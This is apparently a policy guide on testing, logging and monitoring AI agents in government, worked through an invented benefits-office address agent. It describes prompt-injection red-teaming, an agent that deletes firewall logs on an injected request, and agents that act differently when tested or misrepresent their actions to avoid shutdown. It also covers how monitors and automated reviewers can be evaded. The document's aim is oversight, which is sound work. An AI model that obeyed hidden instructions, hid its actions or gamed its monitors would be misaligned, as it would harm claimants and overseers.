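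The memo sets seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. The first is pre-launch testing that reflects expected real-world outcomes. An agency that can't inspect a supplier's model may query it and study the answers, or send the supplier test data and get the results back. The second is an impact assessment, which must compare the expected benefit with the existing process and cover data quality, costs, and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. The other five, which apply mainly after launch, are monitoring, operator training, human oversight with a fail-safe where practicable, timely human review or appeal for people affected by a decision, and a way for users and the public to give feedback.

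GSA has turned this into a procedure. Whitman writes that a GSA team must submit an impact statement, an independent evaluation plan and the results of real-world tests before launching a high-impact use. The team must also re-register the system each year. The memo sets no maximum error rate, so an agency could carry out all seven practices and still launch an agent that makes too many mistakes.

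Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI. Several changed their inventories around the deadline, and some removed the high-impact label from certain uses, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. In the end, 12% of the listed uses were high-impact. Agencies presumed another 110 to be high-impact but then decided they weren't, often because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, called that definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

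In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, adopted a reading of "principal basis" that leaves out many uses. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), AI output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. OPM added that human oversight alone doesn't exempt a use. This is consistent with M-25-21, under which a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool can strongly influence an outcome and still avoid the safeguards.

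OPM's test is reasonable if officials actually review the agent's proposals, but it is hard to verify that they do. The approval record may look the same whether a caseworker opens the tenancy agreement, checks the address and decides for herself, or clicks "accept" on, say, 200 proposals in an hour and lets the agent decide.

M-25-21 also exempts small, short pilots from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies them, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency still applies the practices where practicable. The benefits office should still test its agent before a pilot, because the pilot's letters go to real claimants. A chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a specific system after a written risk assessment, but must renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. The memo does not cover AI in national security systems,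 which other policies govern.

The Department of Homeland Security has gone further on waivers. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports that a directive in force since September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a rule with "its own off switch is not a rule", and pointed out that the waivers need no independent review and have no expiry date. Waivers must still be consistent with government-wide policy, so on paper the department can't use them to escape M-25-21's conditions. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) complains more broadly that M-25-21 leaves so much to each agency that consistent implementation is harder.

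The memo replaced a Biden-era one, M-24-10, and appears to still be in force. OMB's list of memoranda showed no successor in early July 2026. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports a new order on 29 September, but three weeks later FedScoop was still citing M-25-21 as OMB's policy on the use of AI. A December 2025 memo, M-26-04, adds duties for suppliers, who must document how they trained a model and how it scored on tests of accuracy and bias, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. M-26-04 expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

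### Building the tests

The benefits office needs a test environment where mistakes do no harm, with, for example, a copy of the claimant database and a letter tool that saves letters to a folder instead of sending them. It also needs three sets of test cases and should score each set separately.

The first set is a random sample of last year's requests. Staff shouldn't pick cases from memory, because they remember the strange ones. Two people should work out the right answer to each request afresh, because last year's outcome may be wrong. If a caseworker entered the wrong flat number and the agent gets it right, a simple comparison would count the agent as wrong. They should also check the agent's steps, because an agent that opened three other claimants' records has failed even if it entered the correct address.

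Random samples contain few rare cases, so the second set consists of rare cases chosen deliberately. Examples are a claimant who has moved into a shelter, a handwritten note from a landlord, two claimants with the same name, and a building too new for the postcode file. Some rare mistakes are far worse than the usual ones. If a claimant has left a violent partner and the agent sends confirmation of the new address to the old one, the partner could find out where the claimant now lives.

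The third set consists of hostile inputs. Testers play the attacker, a practice called red teaming. They hide instructions in tenancy agreements, forge documents and write messages that pretend to come from a supervisor. The six agencies describe an agent that installs security updates and receives an ordinary request to install one, which also politely asks it to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The benefits office could run a similar test by adding a second request to a genuine address change. It should also cause failures on purpose, for example by making the postcode search time out, to see whether the agent stops or guesses.

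Testers need to run the same case more than once, since an agent may take different actions even when the input looks identical. Suppose an agent mishandles a particular tenancy agreement in one run out of 20. A single test would miss the problem 95% of the time, and ten runs would still miss it about 60% of the time (0.95^10). The office would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Running every case that many times would be impractical, but it may be worth doing for the few where a failure would be disastrous.

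### Why public benchmarks don't replace an agency's own tests

An agency might hope to avoid much of this work by relying on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a scoring method for comparing AI systems. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) looked for one that would suit a public body, using five criteria derived from research on public administration. The tasks should form a process in which later steps depend on earlier ones, be realistic, and either come from the public sector or be subject to the same requirements. The benchmark should also report cost and fairness (whether the agent works equally well for different groups of people).

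The researchers searched conference proceedings and a preprint archive for papers on benchmarks for language-model agents, and found 1,312. They then used a language model to assess the papers against the criteria. To check its assessments, they labelled 54 of the papers by hand, with two people on each, and refined the definitions over three rounds.

No benchmark met all five criteria. Only 1.9% of the papers reported fairness and 20.7% reported cost, and one paper reported both. Eight benchmarks were both process-based and specific to the public sector, but they covered subjects such as court administration, climate finance and logistics, and none was close to the work of a benefits office.

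The model's labels are unreliable in places. In the comparison with human labels, the model labeled 27% of papers as process-based, while people labeled only 9% that way. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that the model's leniency makes their conclusion safer, since stricter labeling would have found even fewer suitable benchmarks. But the model labeled only 15% of papers as relevant to the public sector, compared with 24% for people, so it may have missed some relevant papers. Their main result probably still holds, because a complete benchmark has to report both cost and fairness, and the model, whose labels on those two criteria matched the human ones fairly well, found only one paper that reported both.

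Benchmark scores, including those suppliers must now provide under M-26-04, can help an office avoid a weak model, but they can't show how often the agent will get an address wrong. The office has to measure that by counting errors in its own cases.

### What a clean test result proves

Suppose the agent handles 300 randomly chosen requests without a mistake. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would do this about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). The office can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. With 20,000 requests a month (an invented figure), a 1% failure rate would mean 200 wrong addresses.

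Under a shortcut called the rule of three, the highest failure rate the office can't rule out after n clean runs is roughly 3 divided by n.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Wrong addresses a month (invented example) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1,900 |
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |

Lowering the upper limit on the error rate tenfold takes ten times as many runs. If staff need five minutes to establish the right answer for each case (another invented figure), 3,000 cases would take them 250 hours. A single mistake in 300 runs would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%, or more than 300 wrong addresses a month in the invented example.

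The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the cases represent real requests, and a test can easily break both assumptions. Running 30 cases ten times each produces 300 results, but the office has still tried only 30 tenancy agreements. If the team rewrites the agent's instructions after every failure and repeats the same 300 cases until all pass, the final score mostly shows that the agent can handle those cases. The last test needs cases that nobody used during development.

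A random sample may also include too few people from a small group to show how often the agent fails for them. If 2% of claimants live in shelters (again an invented figure), a sample of 300 will include about six of them, and six runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 39% for that group.

Even 3,000 fresh, well-chosen cases come from the past, and the test result applies only to the version of the agent that the office tested. The result also does not carry over to a new use. In FedScoop's report, Bowman warned that one part of an agency will pick up a model that another part tested and reviewed for a different mission.

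The failure rate among ordinary requests can't measure security, because attackers choose what they send. If one forged document in a thousand fools the agent, an attacker who finds it will send it repeatedly. Passing the hostile tests means only that the agent resisted the attacks the testers thought of.

The six agencies warn that an agent may also behave better in a test than in real work. The office can make its test system look as much like the real one as possible, with realistic names and no folder labelled "test". This reduces the problem, but the office can't be sure the problem is gone, which is one reason to keep monitoring after launch.

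### What result would stop the launch

The programme owner should write down the conditions for stopping before the tests begin. An owner who sets them afterwards, with a launch date, a contract and a score that is almost good enough, may be tempted to choose conditions the agent already meets.

Some failures should stop the launch even if they happen only once. In the benefits office, these would include opening an unrelated claimant's record, obeying an instruction hidden in a document, or sending a claimant's new address to a former partner. The team would have to find the cause and fix it, preferably by removing one of the agent's permissions, and then test again.

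For ordinary mistakes, the office needs a maximum error rate, and the obvious benchmark is the error rate of its own staff. Suppose caseworkers get 0.5% of addresses wrong (an invented figure). To show with 95% confidence that the agent does better, the office could require 598 runs without a mistake, but an agent with a true error rate of 0.1% would fail that test about 45% of the time. A longer test that allows no more than two mistakes in about 1,260 runs gives the same confidence, and the same agent would pass it about 87% of the time.

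If the agent fails the test, the office may be able to limit it to a narrower set of requests and test it again. For example, if most of the mistakes involve handwritten documents, the office could leave those requests to caseworkers and retest the agent on new cases that have only typed documents.

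## Recording what agents do

To keep track of agents once they are doing real work, the benefits office needs an agent register, a separate identity for each agent, and a log that the agents can't alter.

Suppose an agent changed 40 claimants' addresses overnight, and the claimants say they never asked for this. If the agent works under a caseworker's login, the log records the changes as the caseworker's. If it has its own login but no entry in the register, staff can see which account made the changes but not who can explain them or shut the agent down. If the agent can edit the log, the changes may not appear there.

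### Registers and identities

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommends giving every agent its own cryptographic key, a secret that the agent's software uses to prove that a request came from that agent. The register should tie each identity to an approved role, and the organisation's systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't listed. Staff should also regularly compare the register with the agents that are running. This can reveal unregistered agents and retired agents whose keys still work.

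The address agent's entry would list its name, purpose, supplier, model version, permissions, programme owner and next review date. A use-case inventory can't replace the register, because a single use such as "address changes" might involve several agents with different permissions. On a platform like GenAI.mil, the software that creates an agent should also create its register entry, since few people will fill in a form for a memo-drafting tool.

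Many people skip all this and give an agent their own password. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this a common pattern and warns that it leaves gaps in accountability. The post also warns against keys that stay valid for a long time, because anyone who finds one can use it. An auditor, however, needs the agent's identity to last, so the office can give the agent one permanent name in the register and a new credential for each case.

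US agencies faced a version of this problem before language-model agents were common. GSA's *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* (2021) covers "digital workers", meaning software that does a task much as a human user would and makes some decisions itself. It builds on an OMB memo, M-19-17, which requires the identities of automated technologies to be "distinguishable, auditable, and consistently managed". Agencies had been using procedures designed for people, which could require details of a digital worker's workstation but not the name of the person responsible for the digital worker. If an identity system requires a first and last name, the playbook suggests entering the team's function as the first name and "DW" with a number as the last.

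Under the playbook, each digital worker has a sponsor, a federal employee responsible for its compliance, and a custodian, an employee or contractor who manages it day to day. The amount of checking depends on a risk score. On a lenient reading, the address agent would get 10 points for working unattended, 55 for handling personal data, 5 for using only the internal network, 5 for affecting ordinary operations, 10 for having a standard account and 10 for acting without human review. The total of 95 makes it "critical", the highest level. For that level, the playbook suggests a sponsor as senior as the chief information officer, and both sponsor and custodian must reconfirm their responsibility every six months. If a caseworker reviewed every change, the score would fall to 90, which is "high", and the sponsor and custodian would reconfirm once a year.

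The two roles suit AI agents, but other parts of the playbook are dated. GSA lets agencies run low-impact digital workers without a separate identity, whereas the six agencies would deny access to any agent that lacks one. The stricter rule is safer because an attacker can use a minor agent to reach more important ones. The playbook also calls for a code review after code changes, but this may not catch a supplier replacing the model, because the office's own code stays the same.

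NIST is still working out how existing identity standards should apply to agents. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to tie an agent's action to the person who authorised it, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Galluzzo (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Booth (2026) added to NIST's series of posts on the subject in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The listing for Galluzzo's November talk still describes the resulting demonstration project as planned. The project should eventually produce a practice guide based on commercial products.

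Agencies can start with existing standards. NIST points to OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving software limited access without sharing a password, and SPIFFE, a framework for issuing identities to software. But the first NIST project won't cover agents from untrusted outside sources. The benefits office may well have to deal with such agents, because claimants can use their own to fill in the form. If a claimant has shared her password with her agent, the office may be unable to tell which of them made the request.

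### What a log entry contains

A useful log entry gives the time, the agent and its model version, the person served, the instruction, the data the agent read, the tool it called, any approval, the result and a way to reverse the action. This invented entry records an address change, which a caseworker had to approve because the claimant gets cheques.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 October 2026, 10:58:41 |
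| Agent and model version | address-agent-02, model version 5.1, office instructions version 17 |
| Person served | Claimant 44718, case 90355 |
| Instruction | Online form received at 10:41: change address to Flat 6, 18 Mill Road |
| Data read | Claimant 44718's name, address and payment method; tenancy agreement (stored copy and fingerprint) |
| Tool called | Update address |
| Approval | Required for cheques; caseworker 212 opened the agreement at 10:57:02 and approved at 10:58:36 |
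| Result | Database confirmed the change from Flat 9, 2 Dock Street to Flat 6, 18 Mill Road |
| Means of reversal | Restore the old address; stop the cheque due on 20 October |

If the claimant complains in March that her cheques have been going to a stranger, an auditor can search the log for her claimant number and find this entry, which shows that caseworker 212 authorised the change. The auditor can then check the register to find the programme owner, who was responsible for letting the agent propose such changes.

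The auditor still has to check the office's own rules to see whether caseworker 212 was allowed to approve cheque cases that day. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that today's technical protocols can show that a system authorised an agent, but not who bears legal responsibility or whether anyone validly granted the authority. The paper promotes a legal registry that its authors designed, but an office can accept the argument without adopting the registry.

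To find out why the change happened, the auditor opens the stored tenancy agreement. Its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents, confirms that this is the file the agent read. If the agreement is a forgery, it fooled both the agent and the caseworker. If it is genuine but gives the address as Flat 16, the agent misread it and the caseworker missed the mistake. The entry also shows that the caseworker had the agreement open for 94 seconds before approving the change. She may have been looking at something else, but an entry that recorded only her approval wouldn't show that she had opened it.

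The agent's other tool calls in the case need entries too, including those that only read data. If the agent opened three unrelated claimants' records while finding the correct address, the final entry alone would not show it.

### Errors in a chain of agents

In the six agencies' example of a hard-to-trace wrong payment, one agent plans the task, another retrieves information and a third carries out the action. Suppose agents like these handle back pay at the benefits office, which owes a claimant two weeks' pay. The planning agent requests the number of weeks to pay, and the retrieval agent misreads a handwritten form and returns "12". The execution agent then pays for 12 weeks. Its log shows that it correctly followed a valid instruction, and the planning agent's log shows a sensible request and a plausible answer. An auditor can find the mistake only by comparing the retrieval agent's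 log with the form. If the three logs identify the case by different numbers, finding the right entry may take days.

The guidance therefore recommends unified audit logs of all exchanges between agents, and a record of each time one agent delegates authority to another. In practice, all three agents should use the same case number, and each entry should identify the earlier entry that prompted it. The auditor can then start from the payment and work backwards.

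Recording what agents do is harder when they run on different organisations' systems. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) list logging across distributed infrastructure as one of the problems with monitoring. They collected these problems from research papers and from workshops with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. NIST mentions a specification, Transaction Tokens, which is meant to carry details of the original authorisation along a chain of people and agents.

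Tracing the mistake doesn't settle who was at fault. The retrieval agent misread one number, but somebody had designed a system that paid out on that number without checking it against anything else.

### Protecting the log

An agent shouldn't write its own log. The six agencies warn that an AI system may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown, and an agent can also be wrong about what it did. In the benefits office, the ordinary software that runs the agent's tools can keep the log instead. It records each request, runs the tool and then records the result.

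The log should be kept on a separate system where the agent's account can't change or delete anything. The agencies also recommend requiring a person to review and approve any request to delete log records. Either measure would have preserved the firewall logs in their example of the update agent.

Staff and attackers can also alter logs. A common safeguard is to calculate each entry's fingerprint from its contents and the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone changes entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and hiding the change means recalculating the fingerprints of that entry and every later one. An administrator with full control of the system could do that, so the office can send the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every day. A rewritten log would not match the fingerprints the auditor already holds.

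This protects entries from later changes, but it doesn't ensure that they were correct when recorded. If the software records the wrong caseworker's number, the entry will still pass every check.

### How much to record and how long to keep it

The simplest policy is to record everything, including all the text that goes into and out of the model. Suppose the office handles 20,000 address changes a month, and each takes 12 steps that produce 50 kilobytes of text apiece (all invented figures). The records would total about 12 gigabytes a month, which fits on a cheap memory stick. But reading them at five minutes per case would take people nearly 1,700 hours a month, roughly the working time of ten full-time staff.

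Much of that text would be repeated, because the model receives the form and its earlier steps again each time it chooses the next step. The six agencies warn that such logs can be huge, loosely structured and mostly useless for oversight, and recommend storage methods that reduce the volume without losing critical information. For example, the office could store the form once and refer to it in later entries.

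An office can instead record only selected events, such as address changes. These records are easier to search and expose less personal data, but the office has to guess in advance what an investigator will need. A sensible compromise is to keep a short entry like the one above for every tool call, and to keep the full text for a shorter period. If a claimant complains or an incident occurs, staff should be able to suspend deletion for that case.

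Public-records and privacy laws limit the choice. In the United States, the Federal Records Act requires federal agencies to document their decisions and essential transactions, partly to protect the rights of people their work directly affects. It also forbids them to destroy records without authority from the National Archives. The Privacy Act of 1974, by contrast, restricts what agencies may keep. When an agency retrieves records by a person's name or number, as the auditor did here, those records may contain only personal information that is "relevant and necessary" to a purpose set by law or presidential order. A US benefits agency would therefore have to justify each field in the log and find or obtain an approved retention schedule, preferably before launch.

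Existing rules suggest quite different periods for keeping logs. OMB's 2021 memo on security logs, M-21-31, required agencies to keep most types for 30 months, the first 12 in active storage and the rest in cheaper storage. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk AI systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The benefits office would need longer than six months if claimants discover a wrong address only at an annual review. Thirty months would cover the review and leave time for an appeal.

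### Who may read the log

A log of address changes is a sensitive database. Each entry records the claimant's old and new addresses so that the change can be reversed, and a leaked entry could tell a violent former partner where the claimant now lives. NIST also warns that people often leave passwords and keys unprotected in logs, where anyone who can read the log can use them. The logging software should remove passwords and keys before it stores an entry.

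The Privacy Act allows an agency's employees to see a record if they need it for their duties. At the benefits office, a caseworker might see entries only for the claimants she is helping, while security staff might see which tools the agent called but not the tenancy agreements. An auditor may need everything for the cases under review. The office should also log who reads the log, since a curious employee could otherwise look up a neighbour without leaving a trace. Claimants generally have a right under the Act to see records about themselves, so staff should be able to produce one person's entries without exposing anybody else's.

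### What a supplier must hand over

When a supplier runs the agent, much of the log may be on the supplier's computers. The Privacy Act covers contractors that operate a system of records for an agency, but it doesn't specify what an agent's log must contain. The EU's six-month rule covers only logs under the user's control, so an office that never obtained the logs may have nothing to keep. Rao and colleagues also say that monitoring is hindered when information about data, model components and incidents isn't shared.

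The benefits office should therefore use the contract to require every entry, including tool calls on the supplier's side, in a format that its own software can read. It also needs to know when the supplier changed the model and when the supplier's staff accessed the system. The supplier should deliver entries continuously, so that the office still has its records if there is a contract dispute or the supplier goes bankrupt.

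Suppliers have legitimate reasons to withhold some material, such as other customers' data or details that would help attackers. But if a supplier can't show what its agent did to a claimant's record, the office will be responsible for decisions it can't explain. Before signing, the office can run one test case and ask the supplier for the complete record. A three-week wait would suggest that an investigation would also be slow.

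### What the records can miss

Some of an agent's work happens outside the monitored system. If the address agent sends a tenancy agreement to an outside translation service, the log can record what it sent and what came back, but not whether the service kept a copy. The six agencies warn that a compromised agent could use such a tool to steal data, or a faulty tool could leak data, without anyone noticing. The office can reduce the risk by routing every call to an outside service through software it controls and removing tools the agent doesn't need.

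Unregistered agents are harder to deal with. Blycha and colleagues write that most organisations contain AI agents that nobody approved, but they support this with legal citations about directors' duties, not a survey. A system that refuses unlisted agents will stop one that presents its own key, but not one that runs on a caseworker's computer and uses her login, because the system identifies only the caseworker. NIST says that agents running on local machines also make a central register hard to maintain. An office is more likely to hear about these agents if it offers staff an easy, approved way to get one than if it only threatens staff with punishment.

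Even a complete log may not show why a model chose an action. The six agencies recommend recording an agent's internal reasoning, and many models can write out their reasoning before they act. That text is useful evidence, but it may leave out the real cause. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) describes an experiment that added hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time. Newer models may do better, but an auditor should treat a model's explanation as another output to check.

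A better way to test a suspected cause is to change it and run the case again. Suppose the auditor thinks small print in the tenancy agreement led the agent to the wrong address. She can run the case 20 times with the small print and 20 times without it, using a test copy of the database. If the agent chooses the wrong address 18 times with the small print and never without it, the small print is almost certainly the cause. She needs the model version that handled the original case, so the contract should also say how long the supplier will keep old versions available.

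## Detecting problems while an agent is working

When the benefits office's agent enters Flat 16 instead of Flat 6, the mistake appears in the log within seconds, but it goes unnoticed until a person or a program checks the entry against the tenancy agreement. Monitoring should find such mistakes before a cheque goes to the wrong flat. It should also show whether the agent is making them more often.

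### What to measure

A good starting point is NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues that NIST published in March 2026. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 outside specialists and one for 157 members of a wider consortium. In all, about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part. The organisers asked participants what they monitored, what they would like to monitor and what prevented them. The researchers also collected 87 papers, then sorted statements from the workshops and papers into six categories of monitoring and a long list of problems.

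This method can show which problems specialists worry about, but not how common the problems are. The papers also date from June 2025 or earlier, before the Pentagon's staff had a tool for building agents. Still, the six categories are useful because an office that thinks only about accuracy or only about security will miss something. The categories don't come with ready-made measures, so the benefits office has to supply its own:

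| Category | What it covers | Measure for the address agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of a random sample of address changes that are wrong |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Minutes per request, failed database searches, cost per case |
| Human factors | Whether people can understand the system and get good results from it | Share of proposed changes that caseworkers reject |
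| Security | Whether the system resists attack and misuse | Attempts to open records outside the case, documents with hidden instructions |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Share of cheque cases with a caseworker's approval in the log |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the wider effects are good for people | Missed payments after a move, for claimants in shelters and for everyone else |

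Minutes per request is the easiest of these measures to collect, since the computer records it anyway. Missed payments take months to appear and may be recorded in another department's database. Workshop participants called the tendency to look only at what is easy to measure the streetlight effect. They also raised Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being informative once people are under pressure to improve it. For example, if managers praise a low rejection rate, caseworkers may stop rejecting changes.

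Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers, while security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. The benefits office could easily neglect them too, because the dashboards that come with security software don't show when a caseworker is confused.

### Missing standards and missing plans

Workshop participants complained that there were no trusted standards for monitoring and asked whether anybody had assessed the commercial tools. NIST has since published drafts on related subjects. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), was open for public comment until October. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026)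 describes this framework as a four-stage method that organisations can use to build their own evaluations.

A method for building evaluations is useful, but the office would still have to decide how many errors should trigger an alert. An agreed standard may take a while. In GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*, NIST official Dunietz says the standards community had "barely got our hands around" measuring older predictive systems when agents arrived.

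The second gap is more worrying because an agency could close it without waiting for NIST. One participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Singh (2026) makes a related point in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*. He argues that describing the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face as having "gone rogue" obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the break-in possible.

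Suppose an alert shows that the address agent has opened an unrelated claimant's record. Staff should correct that case and ask why the agent's permissions allowed it. For each kind of alert, the office should decide in advance who receives it, how soon they must review it, and what they may switch off. Otherwise, an alert sent to a shared mailbox on Friday evening may go unread until Monday.

### Fixed rules

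The simplest monitoring software checks each action against rules that people have written. In the benefits office, the rules might raise an alert if the agent opens a second claimant's record during one case, changes a claimant's address twice in a week, or lists ten unrelated claimants at one flat. The last pattern could be a sign of fraud or of a new shelter opening.

Some rules can block an action as well as report it. GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents* describes a government suite that prevents agents from deleting files or emailing people outside the government, and caps the number of recipients. The office should treat a blocked attempt as an alert too, because blocking the action does not fix whatever caused the agent to try it.

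Fixed rules are inexpensive and predictable, and staff can explain them to an auditor. However, they catch only problems that somebody anticipated. A rule can detect a 16-digit card number, but it can't detect that a claimant's address should be Flat 6 rather than Flat 16, because both are valid addresses. Rules are therefore best at catching agents that exceed their permissions and worst at catching ordinary errors.

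### Comparison with normal behaviour

Other monitoring software learns what an agent usually does and flags departures. It needs a baseline and a threshold beyond which somebody will investigate. Workshop participants asked how to establish baselines and stressed the need for thresholds that trigger a review or a correction.

Suppose the address agent handles 900 requests each working day and normally passes 3% of them, or 27, to a caseworker (all figures here are invented). The daily number will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 5. An alert set at three standard deviations goes off when the agent passes on 43 or more cases in a day, or fewer than 12. A supplier's update that doubles the rate to 6% would trigger it almost at once.

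But if the rate rises slowly to 3.5%, the daily alert will go off on only about 3% of days. A monthly comparison is much more likely to catch this, because the agent would pass on about 700 cases out of 20,000 instead of 600, a difference of four standard deviations. The office should therefore run daily comparisons to catch sudden failures and monthly ones to catch gradual failures.

Normal behaviour isn't necessarily correct. If the agent has misread handwritten sevens since its first day, those mistakes are part of the baseline. Legitimate changes can cause alerts, for example when thousands of students move at the end of term.

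The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies warn that an attacker who uses a trusted agent's identity can evade detection tuned to normal behaviour. For example, a thief with the address agent's stolen key could redirect two cheques a day without noticeably changing the daily numbers.

### Internal steps

The six agencies recommend monitoring everything an agent does, including its internal processes, not just its inputs and outputs. Software that checks only the form and the final address would miss an agent looking through neighbours' records along the way, but the agent's tool calls would show this immediately.

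The agencies also advise comparing an agent's current goals with the approved ones before it acts, and flagging differences between its stated plans and its actions. For example, the address agent may write that it will search for a postcode but then request a list of everyone in the building. The agencies suggest using several independent monitoring systems to check the agent's reports against the system logs. A simple comparison will catch cases where the agent reports reading the tenancy agreement but the log contains no request for the file.

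A model's written reasoning can also be useful to a monitor, although models often leave out the real cause of an answer. Baker and colleagues (2025) used one language model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. Baker and colleagues called the early signs promising but wanted more research on how to build such monitors.

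### How an automated reviewer works

An automated reviewer can judge things that no fixed rule covers. The benefits office might give a second language model the form, the tenancy agreement and the agent's steps, and ask it whether the agreement names the claimant, whether it contains the address on the form, and whether the tenancy has started. The reviewer answers each question with a reason, then either clears the case or flags it for a caseworker.

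NIST is developing tools along these lines. NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* describes "probes", language models that check another model's claims against trusted documents using a strict list of criteria. The test system is an agent that answers a research question from a fixed set of documents and cites a passage for each claim. Three of the probes then examine every citation:

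- Faithfulness: does the passage support the claim?
- Completeness: does the claim reflect the passage's full message, including its doubts?
- Sufficiency: is the passage strong enough evidence for a claim this broad?

Each probe records its verdict and reasons in a machine-readable format. Together these records form an audit trail from each claim back to its source. For the address agent, a probe might record that page 1 of the agreement names the claimant and gives Flat 6, so the document supports the change. An auditor could check that in seconds. The sufficiency question would also be valuable, since an agreement that starts next month is poor evidence of a current address, even though it is faithful evidence of a future one.

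The probes rely on documents that people chose for their trustworthiness, whereas a tenancy agreement comes from whoever filled in the form. If the agreement is forged, an address copied correctly from it will still pass the faithfulness check. To catch the forgery, the office needs a source outside the case, such as a landlord register or a call to the claimant's old phone number.

The work is also at an early stage. NIST's *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems* (2026), the slides from an April webinar, lists measuring the improvement in accuracy as a future step and gives no figure for how often the probes are right. Another planned step is to let the agent correct whatever the probes find. This could remove many errors, but an agent that keeps revising until the probes find nothing will be left with the errors they can't detect. An office that tries this should record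 the probes' first results as well as their last.

### How accurate automated reviewers are

Recent evidence is mixed, and none of it gives a single accuracy figure that the benefits office could use. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for testing such reviewers developed by the research organisation RAND, summarises earlier work. Reviewers can agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other. But a reviewer may change its verdict when its instructions are worded differently, and it may favour long answers or its own output. Its stated confidence may not match its accuracy, and it sometimes makes things up.

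In the benefits office, if the same model both processes a request and reviews it, it may misread the same handwriting twice and approve its own mistake. A model from another supplier is a better reviewer, though the two models can still share a weakness. The reviewer will also read any hidden instruction in the tenancy agreement, so it should have no tools and no power to change a record.

Across several fields, a simple reviewer with a written list of criteria did as well as more complex methods or better. But precise criteria may not be enough to make verdicts reliable. *The Stability Trap* (2026), a study of language models that audit whether another system followed its instructions, disputes the idea that verdicts are more reliable when the instructions are objective. It also notes that an apparent failure may be real or may be the reviewer's measurement error.

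A language model made this kind of error when Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues used it in their search for public-sector benchmarks. It labelled three times as many papers process-based as people did, so at least two-thirds of those labels were wrong by the human standard. Sorting papers differs from checking addresses, but both tasks require a model to apply written criteria to documents.

Private companies seem to be getting warier of letting AI agents change live systems. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on VentureBeat's surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July, 75% of respondents allowed agents to make certain changes to live systems based on automated evaluations alone, or were preparing to within a year. In August, the share was 56%. A drop that large in one month may partly reflect who answered,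 so it is weak evidence of a trend.

The benefits office can measure how well its own reviewer catches mistakes by planting some. Staff could copy 50 old cases into a test system, change each address slightly and count how many the reviewer flags. If it flags 45, its detection rate is 90%, with a plausible range of about 78% to 97% (these figures are also invented). The planted mistakes should resemble real ones, because a reviewer that flags a street in the wrong city may still miss a wrong flat number.

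### How many alerts to expect

Even a good reviewer can produce mostly false alerts when mistakes are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that the address agent takes 20,000 actions a month and gets 0.5% of them, or 100, wrong. If a reviewer catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of the 19,900 correct actions, staff receive 90 real alerts and 398 false ones. About 18% of the 488 alerts are real, and the reviewer misses ten errors.

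The 2% applies to 19,900 actions, while the 90% applies to only 100. The table compares this case with two variations, also invented. In the first, the office makes the reviewer less sensitive, so it catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 0.5% of correct actions. In the second, the original reviewer watches a better agent that gets only 0.1% of actions wrong.

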